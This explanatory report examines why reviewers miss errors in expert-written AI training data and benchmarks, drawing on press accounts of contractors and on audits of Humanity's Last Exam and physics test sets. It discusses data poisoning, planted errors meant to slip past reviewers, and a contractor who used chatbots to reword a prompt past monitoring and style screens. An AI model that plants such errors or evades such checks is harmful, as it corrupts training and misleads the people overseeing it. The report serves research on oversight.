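# Errors that reviewers cannot catch in expert-written AI training data

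## How expert demonstrations are made and why a wrong one can pass review

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. They then train it on a much smaller set of material made to teach it to answer questions and carry out tasks as they intend. People write much of this second set, and many of them are now programmers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and scientists. An expert contractor is a person with professional or academic training who is paid by the hour or by the task to produce AI training data.

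The most direct product of this work is the demonstration: a prompt together with a complete worked answer that a model learns to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on demonstrations, so that its answers come to resemble them. For a prompt x and an expert's answer made up of the tokens (words or word fragments) y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the network to lower the quantity

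loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which falls as the model gives each successive token of the expert's answer a higher probability. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is true. A wrong drug dose and a right one enter the sum in the same way, so accuracy rests on the writer and on the reviewer, the person who accepts, corrects or rejects a demonstration before the developer uses it. The trouble starts when the reviewer cannot tell a right answer from a subtly wrong one.

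### Who writes the answers

AI companies first relied on general crowd workers. In *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza (2026) traces ChatGPT's fluency to thousands of people whom firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired to write sample replies and grade the model's own. By about the start of 2025, the industry was worried about a plateau because models trained this way sounded clever but remained unreliable. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code compiles and prints what it should, which lets a model improve by trial and error. Financial analysis and advertising copy can't be checked this way, so AI companies began paying professionals to write down, in detail, what good work looks like.

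Much of the demand for experts arose where automatic checks were missing, which is also where a wrong answer is hardest to catch. But experts are also in demand where automatic tests exist. Mercor, one of the largest firms in the business, hires more software engineers than any other kind of expert, followed by people in finance, medicine and law, its chief executive told CNN for Gold's *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (2026). Automatic tests have evidently not removed the need for a programmer's judgement.

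The developers mostly buy through intermediaries. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) adds Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1. Mercor, whose clients include OpenAI and Anthropic, took on more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). Mercor said in February 2026 that it paid contractors more than $1 million a day. By August its figure was more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

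### From commission to training

A project begins with a developer, whom the contractors usually know only as "the client". The intermediary recruits and screens the writers and gives them a brief. The fullest public account of how this works is *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025), written by Mercor's own staff. It describes how the firm built a set of tasks for testing AI models in banking, consulting, law and primary care. A test set serves a different purpose from training data, but contractors do much the same work for both. Candidates had an interview of 30 to 45 minutes, and promising ones then took a paid assessment of one to two hours. The 137 experts who worked on the project averaged more than seven years in their industries.

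One of the published tasks shows the sequence. A banker writes a prompt in which the investment firm TPG considers buying a European distributor of heating and air-conditioning supplies. The model must use an attached spreadsheet to calculate the investors' return and the fund manager's share of the profit (the "carry") for a sale in 2028 and a sale in 2029. A reviewer approves the prompt, rejects it or returns it with requests for changes. After approval, the banker writes a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria for grading an answer. One of the ten criteria here requires a carry of $16.671 million for the 2028 sale, give or take about 1%. A reviewer then examines the rubric. Language-model tools comment on the drafts, but Mercor holds the expert responsible for the result.

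In the training projects that Dzieza describes, contractors spend several hours on each task, writing the prompt, the ideal answer and the rubric, which other workers then review. Some also write a "reasoning trace", which sets out every step towards the answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. The client may want only tasks that its current model fails, which pushes the work towards the limit of what either a machine or a generalist can check. Large projects divide the labour further. A school social worker in Florida told El Cronista (*La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*) that her team of 40 writes instructions based on fictional cases, a second team reviews the AI's answers, and a third adds information.

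Accepted demonstrations go to the developer for supervised fine-tuning. The rubrics are also used in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them against the rubric, and training pushes the model towards high scores. The $16,671 thousand in the banker's rubric is a reference answer, which the grader treats as correct and judges other answers against. An error in a reference answer penalises the model for being right, which is a different kind of harm from that done by an error in a demonstration.

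Because there is so much of this material, a buyer can review a random sample, called a spot check, instead of examining everything. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a test of medical conversation, or about 185 each. Two rates describe how well a reviewer judges the demonstrations he or she examines. The detection rate is the probability that the reviewer finds the fault in a faulty demonstration, and the false alarm rate is the probability that the reviewer reports a fault in a correct one. Both matter because a reviewer who objected to everything would have a perfect detection rate without helping the buyer tell faulty demonstrations from correct ones.

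*ProfBench* (2025) is a test set for which reviewers with experience in the writer's field had to approve each stage of the work. They marked 41.4% of the expert-written criteria as needing improvement at some point. Some of the improvements may have concerned wording, and the figure does not count the faults that reviewers missed.

### When a reviewer cannot find the fault

An unverifiable error is one that the assigned reviewer cannot detect with the knowledge, tools and time available. The definition depends on the reviewer, so an error that is unverifiable for one reviewer can be obvious to another.

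A short piece of code makes the point. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, of OpenAI, published it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). The task asks for a Python function that opens files inside a folder named "/safedir" and refuses to open any others. In condensed form, the answer runs:

```python
import os

def get_file_object(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
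        raise PermissionError("outside the safe folder")
    return open(full_path)
```

The function first converts the request into a full path, then tests whether that path starts with the eight characters "/safedir".

| Requested path | Where the file is | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | inside the folder | opens it, correctly |
| /etc/passwd | elsewhere | refuses, correctly |
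| /safedir/../etc/passwd | elsewhere, by way of a step upwards | refuses, correctly |
| /safedir_old/payroll.txt | in a neighbouring folder | opens it, wrongly |

The code runs and passes the ordinary test of one file inside the folder and one outside. It also blocks the well-known trick of using two dots to climb out of the folder. But it accepts any path that begins with the characters "/safedir", including "/safedir_old", which is a different folder. A reviewer who has met this mistake before can spot it in seconds and prove it with one more test, but one who hasn't could try sensible paths for hours without finding it.

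McAleese and colleagues printed the example to show the work of CriticGPT, a language model that identifies faults in answers. CriticGPT flagged the test on the first characters, and its output included a suggestion to compare whole folder names instead. It also flagged the risk of symbolic links, which are entries inside a folder that lead to files somewhere else. Comparing folder names fixes the problem in the last row of the table but does not by itself follow such links to their targets, so a reviewer who asked only for that repair would still approve a flawed function.

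Even an experienced reviewer may lack the knowledge needed to catch an error. The code reviewers at OpenAI reported a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and consult manuals, but some did not know the libraries it used. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, a 2026 ethnographic study, followed a development team with a wider gap in knowledge, whose project manager said "We are not experts in this domain". The team had too few expert dialogues, so it generated synthetic ones modelled on them, which could copy a fault in an original many times.

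*FindTheFlaws* (2025), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, is a collection of right and wrong worked answers for research on oversight. The researchers asked 20 specialists, 17 of them with doctorates, to revise or rewrite false solutions to hard problems in biology, chemistry and physics. Each solution proceeds in numbered steps to a wrong answer, with one clear first error. They asked for errors that would deceive a non-expert who had time to look up formulas and definitions and check the arithmetic. To catch such an error, a reviewer has to know whether a step is valid for that particular problem, even when the formula and arithmetic are correct. These instructions describe the intended effect and don't show how many people the solutions would fool.

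Even a reviewer who knows the field may not have time to apply that knowledge. The clinicians who checked medical answers for Recchia and colleagues spent a median of 29 minutes on each multiple-choice question, and OpenAI's contractors took around 50 minutes to review one piece of code. The professional tasks in Mercor's test set would take an expert 2.7 hours on average. If the banker in the example had overlooked the instruction to set aside 5% of the profit for the company's managers before calculating the carry, the rubric would have listed about $17,548 thousand as the correct answer, and a response with the actual correct figure of $16,671 thousand would have failed. Neither number looks odd, so to choose between them the reviewer has to trace the calculation back through the spreadsheet, which is a good part of the original job.

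A trustworthy reference answer lets reviewers check the final answer quickly, but not the steps leading to it. Recchia and colleagues had a model corrupt 95 solutions to university-level problems, mostly in mathematics and the sciences, and four still ended in the right answer despite serious errors in the working. With 648 programming problems, human annotators found something wrong in 323 of the model-written explanations that had reached the correct verdict on the code. Models learn from the working in a demonstration as well as the result, so a reviewer who checks only the final answer leaves most of the text unexamined.

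In some cases, no test exists that experts would agree on. For the law questions in *FindTheFlaws*, language models wrote arguments for opposite answers to the same bar-exam problem, and three experienced attorneys judged every sentence. In contract law, at least two of the three found fault with 104 of 268 sentences, and another 45 drew an objection from only one attorney. In evidence law, 58 of 254 sentences drew an objection from only one attorney. Across both subjects, then, a second qualified reader would not have backed the objection on roughly a fifth of the sentences. Because both sides of each question were written in fluent legal prose, a reviewer would also have to know the rule and its exceptions well enough to say which argument misapplied it.

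A surgical resident who reviewed arguments over 55 medical textbook questions noted that in two of them the official answer was better than the listed alternative, but an unlisted option would have been best. A reviewer who compared only the two listed answers would have approved the official one, because seeing the fault requires knowing about a treatment the question doesn't mention. In a separate set of 319 exam questions, neither of two clinicians reached the answer in the key for 97 of them. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether the clinicians had erred, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed, and they excluded those questions from their results.

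The makers of a test set can leave out contested tasks. *Xpertbench* (2026), a collection of 1,346 professional tasks, excluded items that rested on subjective preference. A developer who wants a model to be useful across a whole profession has less freedom to do this. Some disagreements are purely about taste. When Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon to make a model funnier, it found that people laugh at different things. Such disagreements involve no error, but in law and medicine there may well be one, and the reviewer's objection is then just one opinion against the writer's.

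### Carelessness, corner-cutting and intent

Wrong answers also have different causes. A careless error is a mistake the writer did not notice. Corner-cutting is knowingly submitting work that the writer did not do or check properly, such as unchecked AI output, to save effort. A planted error is one that someone inserts on purpose, either a saboteur or a researcher testing reviewers. Data poisoning is deliberately altering training data to change how the trained model behaves, as a saboteur might do by planting errors.

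The "/safedir" function could have reached a reviewer by any of these routes. One programmer might check the first characters of the path out of habit and not think of the neighbouring folder. Another might paste the task into a chatbot and submit the answer. This is plausible because ChatGPT wrote the published function, and Mercor says it has caught some contractors using AI. A third might know about the gap and want a model to learn it. All three would submit identical code, so the reviewer couldn't tell from the code how it was produced. Evidence about intent has to come from drafts, activity logs, or the writer's other submissions.

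McAleese and colleagues tested part of this by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code, then training models to predict whether a given piece had been tampered with. Small models did poorly, and larger ones did steadily better. However, telling tampered code from untouched code is easier than telling malicious errors from careless ones. The inserted bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to spot, than a second set of bugs from ordinary model output. Some of that difference comes from selection, because the second set included only bugs that a human rater had already caught.

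Intent may be easier to detect across a whole dataset than in a single demonstration, because a saboteur can choose where to put an error and repeat it there. Careless errors occur wherever an expert's attention lapses or knowledge runs out.

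## What reports from the trade and from similar work show

The main press accounts of expert data work contain no confirmed case of a contractor deliberately planting errors. Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers for one of them, and another, AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, draws on over 50 in-depth conversations with people who worked for Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary, and for its competitors. The interviewees describe exhaustion, anger and, in one instance, cheating, but none describes writing a wrong answer to damage a model.

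An insider has sabotaged AI training in at least one case. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. Press accounts at the time described tampering with code, which doesn't require getting a wrong answer past a reviewer.

Some contractors resent the work, which gives them a possible motive for sabotage but is not evidence that any of them has acted on it. A documentary-maker quoted by Dzieza compared the work to being handed a shovel and told to dig his own grave, and an illustrator who had lost most of her commissions said she hated generative AI. But the illustrator took the job to pay her rent, and a contractor who submits bad work risks losing that income.

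### Why the lack of a case tells us little

For the public to learn of a planted error, someone has to find it, recognise that the writer put it there on purpose, and let the news out. If d, r and p are the probabilities of those three steps, each given the one before, the chance that any one planted error leads to a public report is

d × r × p.

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers find one planted error in ten and recognise one in five of those as deliberate, and that one in five of the recognised cases becomes public. Each planted error then has a 0.4% chance of being publicly reported. If 100 contractors had each planted one error, and the cases were independent, the chance of no public report would be 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%. If each of the three steps had a probability of one half, that chance would be less than two in a million, and the absence of public reports would be very good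 evidence that no such campaign had taken place.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for expert data work, but there are reasons to think all three are low. Reviewers miss subtle errors, and a planted error can look exactly like a careless one. The trade is also unusually secretive. One Mercor agreement that Dzieza quotes lets contractors describe their work only in broad terms, such as providing expertise in a field to improve models for a leading lab. Workers on public forums are so afraid of breaking these agreements that they invent additional code names for their projects, which already have them. A contractor for Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that the company strictly forbids workers even to discuss who they suspect the client is.

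The way companies dismiss people also hides the reasons. On DataAnnotation, Surge AI's platform, workers often learn that they have lost the job only when they log in and find no tasks. A contractor removed for planting errors would see the same empty page as one removed for working slowly, and their colleagues could not tell the two cases apart either. The company has little reason to disclose that a contractor planted errors, since it sells verified human expertise.

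The lack of reports counts against the possibility that a large group of contractors repeated a crude error for months, because reviewers would have had many chances to notice and many people would have had to keep it secret. It is weaker evidence against a single expert planting a few subtle errors, since there would be much less to find.

### Corner-cutting under a deadline

The evidence for corner-cutting is much firmer, because a company with an interest in denying it has admitted it. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, in the article that Mint carried, that the software is there partly to stop them using AI to critique the AI, and that the company had caught some doing so. She did not say how many. When a contractor hands the critique to a chatbot, the client pays for an expert's judgement but gets a model's,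 which may have the same gaps the client hired the expert to fill.

A retail specialist told Dzieza how she came to do something similar. Her job was to write requests for business dashboards that a model would fail to carry out, and her target time fell from eight hours a task to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, gave her prompt to Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked how to change it so that they couldn't answer it. Then she had another chatbot check whether the result sounded machine-written and, if so, make it sound more human. Data companies all forbid this, and their employees describe a constant battle to keep AI-written material out. But a screen for chatbot style would have had little to detect after she had the prompt reworded.

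Her account shows a weakness in using activity logs to judge intent, though it concerns the prompt and so does not show that any answer was wrong. Another of Dzieza's interviewees, a television producer called Chris, also switched off the tracker, but he did it to read the instructions off the clock and, when he ran over the target time, to finish the task unpaid. The gap in his log would look to the company like the gap in hers, although she was consulting a chatbot.

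People across the industry told Dzieza that deadlines are shrinking for commercial reasons. A developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry, for example, and orders data from an intermediary. The intermediary recruits chemists, delivers a batch and stops the work while the developer trains on it and tests the effect. The developer may then ask for something slightly different. If the new instructions make each task longer, the intermediary's quoted price no longer covers the hours, so it cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said that demands had risen while time and pay fell. One of them, Katya, had her first project cancelled within days of joining. A later project was almost identical, except that she also had to find prompts that defeated the model, in the same time and for $8 an hour less.

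Managers threatened to remove people who were too slow, and Chris saw colleagues disappear the day after they mentioned going over the target on a hard task. Some guidance was also poor. Chris recalled asking for clarification and receiving a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment". Under these conditions, experts may skip checks they know how to do, and those who have misunderstood the brief may have no one to ask. Mercor's spokeswoman replied that the contracts are for projects that can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job.

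Pay rules can have a similar effect. On some Outlier projects, contractors who ran past the time limit could continue at a lower rate, but they received nothing if they also used up the extra time. A teacher with a doctorate told AlgorithmWatch that she had spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. She fixed one but could not identify the other or clear its flag, and she was close to losing all payment for the task. A contractor in that position has to clear the flag to be paid, and changing the wording at random is easier than finding out whether there is a real mistake. AlgorithmWatch does not report that she made random changes, and Outlier did not answer its specific questions about pay. Steve McKinney, a former contractor, sued Scale AI in December 2024 over similar practices, including too little time to complete tasks.

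Contractors therefore have reasons besides laziness to cut corners, and doing so can be worthwhile given what they are paid and how likely they are to be caught. But pressure affects people differently. Chris, for example, worked unpaid hours. An automotive journalist who critiques AI-written news articles for Mercor told the Wall Street Journal that the work was challenging and had improved his own writing.

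### Reviewers told to work outside their fields

When a writer cuts corners, the damage is smaller if the reviewer knows the subject. In December 2024, TechCrunch obtained internal guidance for people who rate the answers of Gemini, Google's chatbot, as contractors for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that the old rules told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new ones said "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping was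 meant to pass the task to someone better qualified.

Android Authority also covered the change, but both outlets relied on TechCrunch, so the wording comes from a single source. Google did not dispute the wording. The company told Engadget that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that accuracy does not have to suffer, because raters judge only what they understand.

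The reply is reasonable for ratings of layout, since a doctor can judge the layout of a legal answer as well as anyone. Its strength depends on whether the note about missing expertise stays with the rating, so that Google can discount the rater's view of the facts. Without the note, a well-written answer that misstates the law gets a good score from someone who judged only the prose. Averaging over many such raters wouldn't help, because they would all miss the same error.

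Rating is only part of the job. Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher whom GlobalLogic hired in 2023, often graded and rewrote AI responses and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). Google's statement covers ratings but not what happens to rewritten answers, which have the form of demonstrations and could introduce errors into training more directly than scores could.

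The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (2025) gave the example of a rater who had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, though she was not an expert on the subject. She worried about the patients who might read them. Google again said that ratings were one of many aggregated data points and did not directly affect its models.

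A company needs enough specialists to send such a task to someone who knows the field. GlobalLogic had "super raters", most with master's degrees or doctorates, but Fraizer writes that they did the same kind of work as the generalists for higher pay. The firm laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025. Later that year, more than 200 contract workers on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning (Goreja, 2025, *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off*, citing WIRED).

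A reviewer who lacks knowledge can sometimes get it from a colleague, but GlobalLogic made that harder too. In early 2025 Levario and other union members used the company's online social channels to circulate a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later the company banned use of those channels during working hours, a policy Levario also described to Fortune (2025). By May, Fraizer reported, content moderators could no longer ask each other too many questions, although the company expected them to be right 97% of the time. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google said that Hitachi employed the workers and was responsible for their conditions. The restrictions make more errors unverifiable in practice by taking away help that reviewers might have used. They don't prove that a particular error got through.

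### Two analogies from software

In two cases from programming, outsiders could inspect the finished work, which journalists writing about data contractors cannot do. Neither case involved AI training data, so both are analogies. One is about what contractors leave out when nobody asks for it, and the other is about people deliberately deceiving reviewers.

#### Freelancers and passwords

For *"If you want, I can store the encrypted password"* (2019), Naiakshina and colleagues hired 43 freelance developers through Freelancer.com for €100 or €200 each. They presented the job as real work for a social network and asked for the part of the system that registers new users. They explicitly told only some of the developers to store passwords securely.

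A well-designed system stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a calculation that is easy to run forwards and very hard to reverse. Before hashing, the system adds random characters called a salt to each password, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. When a user logs in, the system repeats the calculation and compares the results. Logging in works just as well if the system stores passwords exactly as users typed them, so a client who tried it out would not notice the problem until someone stole the database.

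Eighteen of the 43 developers first delivered a system that stored passwords as typed. Fifteen of those 18 had received no instruction about security. The researchers then asked the 18 to store the passwords securely, and they all sent new versions. The request had a large effect, but it didn't give developers knowledge they lacked. Of the 43 final solutions, only 12 used bcrypt or PBKDF2, the two methods in the set designed to make guessing passwords slow. Ten used MD5, an outdated hash that modern computers compute very quickly. Eight used Base64, which only rewrites text in a different set of characters, without encrypting it, so anyone can reverse it in a moment.

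The Base64 answers are the most instructive for reviewers, because a client who had asked for security and then looked in the database would see strings of seemingly meaningless characters and might well be satisfied. The developer may have been satisfied too, since several participants misunderstood what secure storage involves. A brief or rubric for training data creates a similar problem when it says "the advice must be safe" without giving reviewers a way to tell whether it is. The study can't show how often expert contractors make such mistakes, because these were cheap jobs on an open marketplace, while AI companies usually screen their experts and have someone review the result.

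#### Flawed patches for Linux

Linux is an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers. Programmers propose small changes to its core, the kernel, by emailing patches, which experienced developers called maintainers review. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used invented identities to send in a few patches that appeared to fix minor bugs but were meant to introduce new flaws. They wanted to find out whether the maintainers, who had not agreed to take part, would notice.

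In April 2021, another student at the university sent in a series of faulty patches, which he said came from a new tool for finding bugs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected another experiment. He refused all contributions from the university and began removing earlier ones. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper on the 2020 experiment, which a leading security conference had accepted. Once the maintainers knew that someone at Minnesota had deceived them, they could no longer assume that a bad patch from there was an honest mistake.

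Linux maintainers and volunteers then re-examined 435 changes that people at the university had contributed in the past. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board published the results in May 2021 in its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*. The review found 349 of the changes correct. Thirty-nine were wrong and still needed fixing, later changes had already repaired another 25, and the rest no longer mattered or fell outside the inquiry. Of the patches that were deliberately flawed, one was actually valid because its author had misunderstood the code. Reviewers had caught or ignored all the others.

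About 15% of the contributions, 64 out of 435, had therefore passed expert review with something wrong in them, and the Board treated them as honest work. None of the handful of planted flaws got through, though there were too few to compare detection rates, and a more skilful attacker might have done better. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that sabotage is the main danger. Kernel maintainers also have advantages that a reviewer of expert demonstrations may not have. They know the code, they discuss patches in public, and their records attach a contributor's address to every change, so they could find one institution's work years later and review it again.

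### What nobody has counted

The press accounts are good evidence that some contractors cut corners, and they describe believably how it happens. After the retail specialist's target time fell, she turned off the monitor and opened a chatbot. But no reporter compared contractors on short deadlines with similar contractors on long ones, so we can't tell from the accounts how many of those who cut corners would have done so even with eight hours.

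The reports also don't show how common such cheating is. Mercor's workforce is so large that the "some" it caught using AI could be ten people or several thousand. Interviews can't replace a count, because reporters looking into working conditions tend to hear from people who are unhappy with them, and any contractor has a good reason not to confess to cheating.

Even an exact number from a company would count only the contractors it caught cutting corners. The share caught equals the share who cut corners multiplied by the chance of catching one who does. For a company that caught 2% of its contractors, the true share would be 4% if its checks found half of all offenders and 40% if they found one in twenty.

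Naiakshina and colleagues could report a rate because they examined all 43 systems, and the Linux volunteers could do so because they went back through all 435 changes. To get an error rate for expert-written AI data, qualified people would likewise have to check every answer in a defined set, including those no one has complained about.

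## What audits of expert-written material have found

AI companies keep their training sets private, so outsiders cannot check every answer in them. Public test sets are the closest substitute. Experts write many of these sets, and other experts review them. Independent teams have rechecked several and counted the faults.

Writing a test question is much like writing a demonstration, but a test answer is usually short, often a number or a choice from a list. A demonstration includes all the working, so it has more places for errors. Many question writers are academics hoping for a prize or co-author credit, whereas contractors are paid for their time. The most important difference is that the makers of the hardest test sets keep only questions that current models get wrong, which makes faulty questions more likely to be kept.

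### How a filter for hard questions collects faulty ones

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 contributors, on subjects from mathematics to classical ballet. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. Every model had to miss an exact-answer question, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. The best 550 questions shared $500,000 in prizes.

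A question with a wrong reference answer gets through this filter easily, because a model that solves the problem correctly won't match the answer. Suppose that 5% of the submitted questions are faulty, that 95% of the faulty ones get past the models, and that only 15% of the sound ones do. The share of faulty questions among those that get through is then

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 25%.

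The writers are as careful as before, but faults are now five times as common. The rates in this illustration are invented, but together they would let through 19% of submissions, about the same proportion as 13,000 out of 70,000. Human review can lower the share of faults again, but Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

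Error rates in such sets are therefore a poor guide to training data in general, which includes demonstrations of routine tasks that have not been filtered in this way. They are a better guide to the projects Dzieza describes, where the client applies much the same filter by accepting only prompts that its current model fails.

### The Yale physics audit

Physicists who used AI models in their research often thought better of them than the models' scores on physics tests suggested. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, looked for the reason by re-examining six of those tests. The team, most of it at Yale University, recruited faculty members and graduate researchers to review problems in their own subfields. When a model's answer had counted as wrong, there were three possible explanations:

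- The model had made a mistake.
- The model was right and the scoring program had failed to recognise it. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.
- The question or the reference answer was faulty. This included ambiguous questions and questions that left out an assumption the solver needed.

Experts wrote three of the tests from scratch: HLE-Physics, which is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam; CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory (roughly, the physics of solids and liquids); and CritPt, which covers research problems from across physics. The other three tests draw on existing exercises and examinations.

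| Test | Origin of questions | Questions in the study | Questions audited | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | experts | 202 | 98 that the model always failed | 86 | at least 43% |
| CMT-Benchmark | experts | 50 | all 50 | 30 | 60% |
| CritPt | experts | 70 | 56, whatever the model's result | 21 | 37.5% of those audited |
| PHYBench | exercises and exams | 100 | 56 that the model always failed | 13 | at least 13% |
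| PRISM-Physics | exercises and exams | 100, drawn at random | 74 that the model failed once | 26 | at least 26% |
| UGPhysics | exercises and exams | 100, drawn at random | 22 that the model failed once | 18 | at least 18% |

To reduce the work of auditing HLE-Physics, the team gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, up to five attempts at each of the 202 questions without images. They dropped a question from the audit once the grader marked an attempt correct. For the remaining 98 questions, reviewers attributed the failure to a faulty question or reference answer in 86 cases, to the grader in four and to the model in eight.

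Those 86 questions are 88% of the ones the reviewers examined, but that percentage is a poor estimate for the whole test because the team had picked the questions most likely to be faulty. They are 43% of all 202 questions, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 104. A model can match a wrong reference answer by making the same mistake as the writer, or it can guess what an ambiguous question was meant to ask. If a tenth of the unaudited questions were also faulty, the total would be about 48%.

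### What an audit of failures misses

On CMT-Benchmark, this shortcut would have missed more than half of the faulty questions. Experts checked all 50 questions and found 30 faulty. Before any corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol had matched the reference answer at least once in four attempts on 36 of the 50. Reviewers who checked only the 14 questions that the model always failed would have missed at least 16 faulty ones.

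Land and Bikel (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven test sets, most of them less specialised than the physics tests, and flagged 874 questions on which stronger models seemed less likely than weaker ones to match the reference answer. GPT-5.4, which they used as a judge, classed 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. Because more than 18,000 questions were unflagged, that 3% is about 550 questions, compared with about 700 among the flagged ones. A buyer who re-checked only the answers that strong models disagreed with would save a great deal of work but miss many faults.

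Even these counts leave out some of the hardest material. Land and Bikel treated every reference answer in GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, as correct because the answers were difficult to judge without expertise in the field.

The share of failed questions that turn out to be faulty also depends on how good the model is. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of the Islamic scholarly tradition, used a trial run of models to flag 462 questions for expert review. The experts corrected 112 of them (24%) and found the other 350 sound. The figure for HLE-Physics was 88%. A model that is stronger in a subject fails fewer sound questions, so faulty ones make up a larger share of its failures, and the 88% partly reflects how good GPT-5.6 Sol is at physics.

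### How bad the faults were

Some of the faults would be just as serious in a demonstration. One HLE-Physics question concerns the angles between stars as seen by two observers, and asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. The writer derived the right expression but made an arithmetic error in the last step, giving −√2 instead of 2 − √2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the quantities nor their ratio can be negative. A reviewer who noticed the minus sign could have rejected the answer without solving the problem.

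An error in one UGPhysics question is harder to catch because the wrong answer sounds like something from a textbook. The question asks whether a particle on a damped spring can ever return to its resting position sooner with less than critical damping. The reference answer is no, but a less damped particle can reach the resting position sooner and swing past it. Critical damping gives the quickest return only if the particle must not overshoot. Several reviewers could approve the reference answer if they all remembered the rule without that condition.

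Other faults in exam questions matter less in demonstrations. One CritPt question asks for the energy of a magnetic system but omits the formula that defines it, and two common conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The question needs repair because a grader will accept only one number, whereas the writer of a demonstration could state which convention the answer uses. The 60% for CMT-Benchmark includes missing assumptions like this, so it probably overstates how often the same experts would write a demonstration that taught something false.

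The CritPt count, by contrast, may be too low because it excludes any wrong reference answers. The reviewers did not have the official answers and had to solve the problems themselves, so the 21 faults they found are all in the questions. Ansari and colleagues note that Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 of the test's problem statements.

The reviewers' own judgements were not always reliable. Each CMT-Benchmark and CritPt problem had a single reviewer, who was supposed to outline an approach before reading any reference solution. Physics PhD students reviewed the HLE-Physics questions and were given an AI-generated preliminary review. Two students examined 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24, which a third reviewer settled. In each disagreement, one student blamed the question or reference answer and the other blamed the grader or the model.

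No reviewer objected to at least 62 of the 86 faulty questions, or 31% of the test, even if all 24 disputed questions were among the 86. Two reviewers agreed on at least 48 of these. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if neither had seen an AI's opinion first, but the basic finding doesn't depend on the disputed questions.

### Disagreement and error

Phan and colleagues had also audited Humanity's Last Exam themselves before its release and reported a much lower figure. They gave two samples of 200 questions to expert reviewers from leading American research universities. If a reviewer disputed an answer, the question's author could reply. After the first round, the organisers searched the whole set for similar problems, such as answers that depended on rounding, and removed or revised the questions. They also checked submissions from authors whose questions reviewers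 had often rejected. The second round gave an estimated expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. With a sample of 200, chance alone could move that by about five percentage points either way.

A further review of questions in biology, chemistry and health gave a rate of about 18%. The rate for the same questions rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, got a higher figure in 2025 when it audited 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. It used independent specialists and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last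 Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at about 29% and describes those answers as incorrect or misleading.

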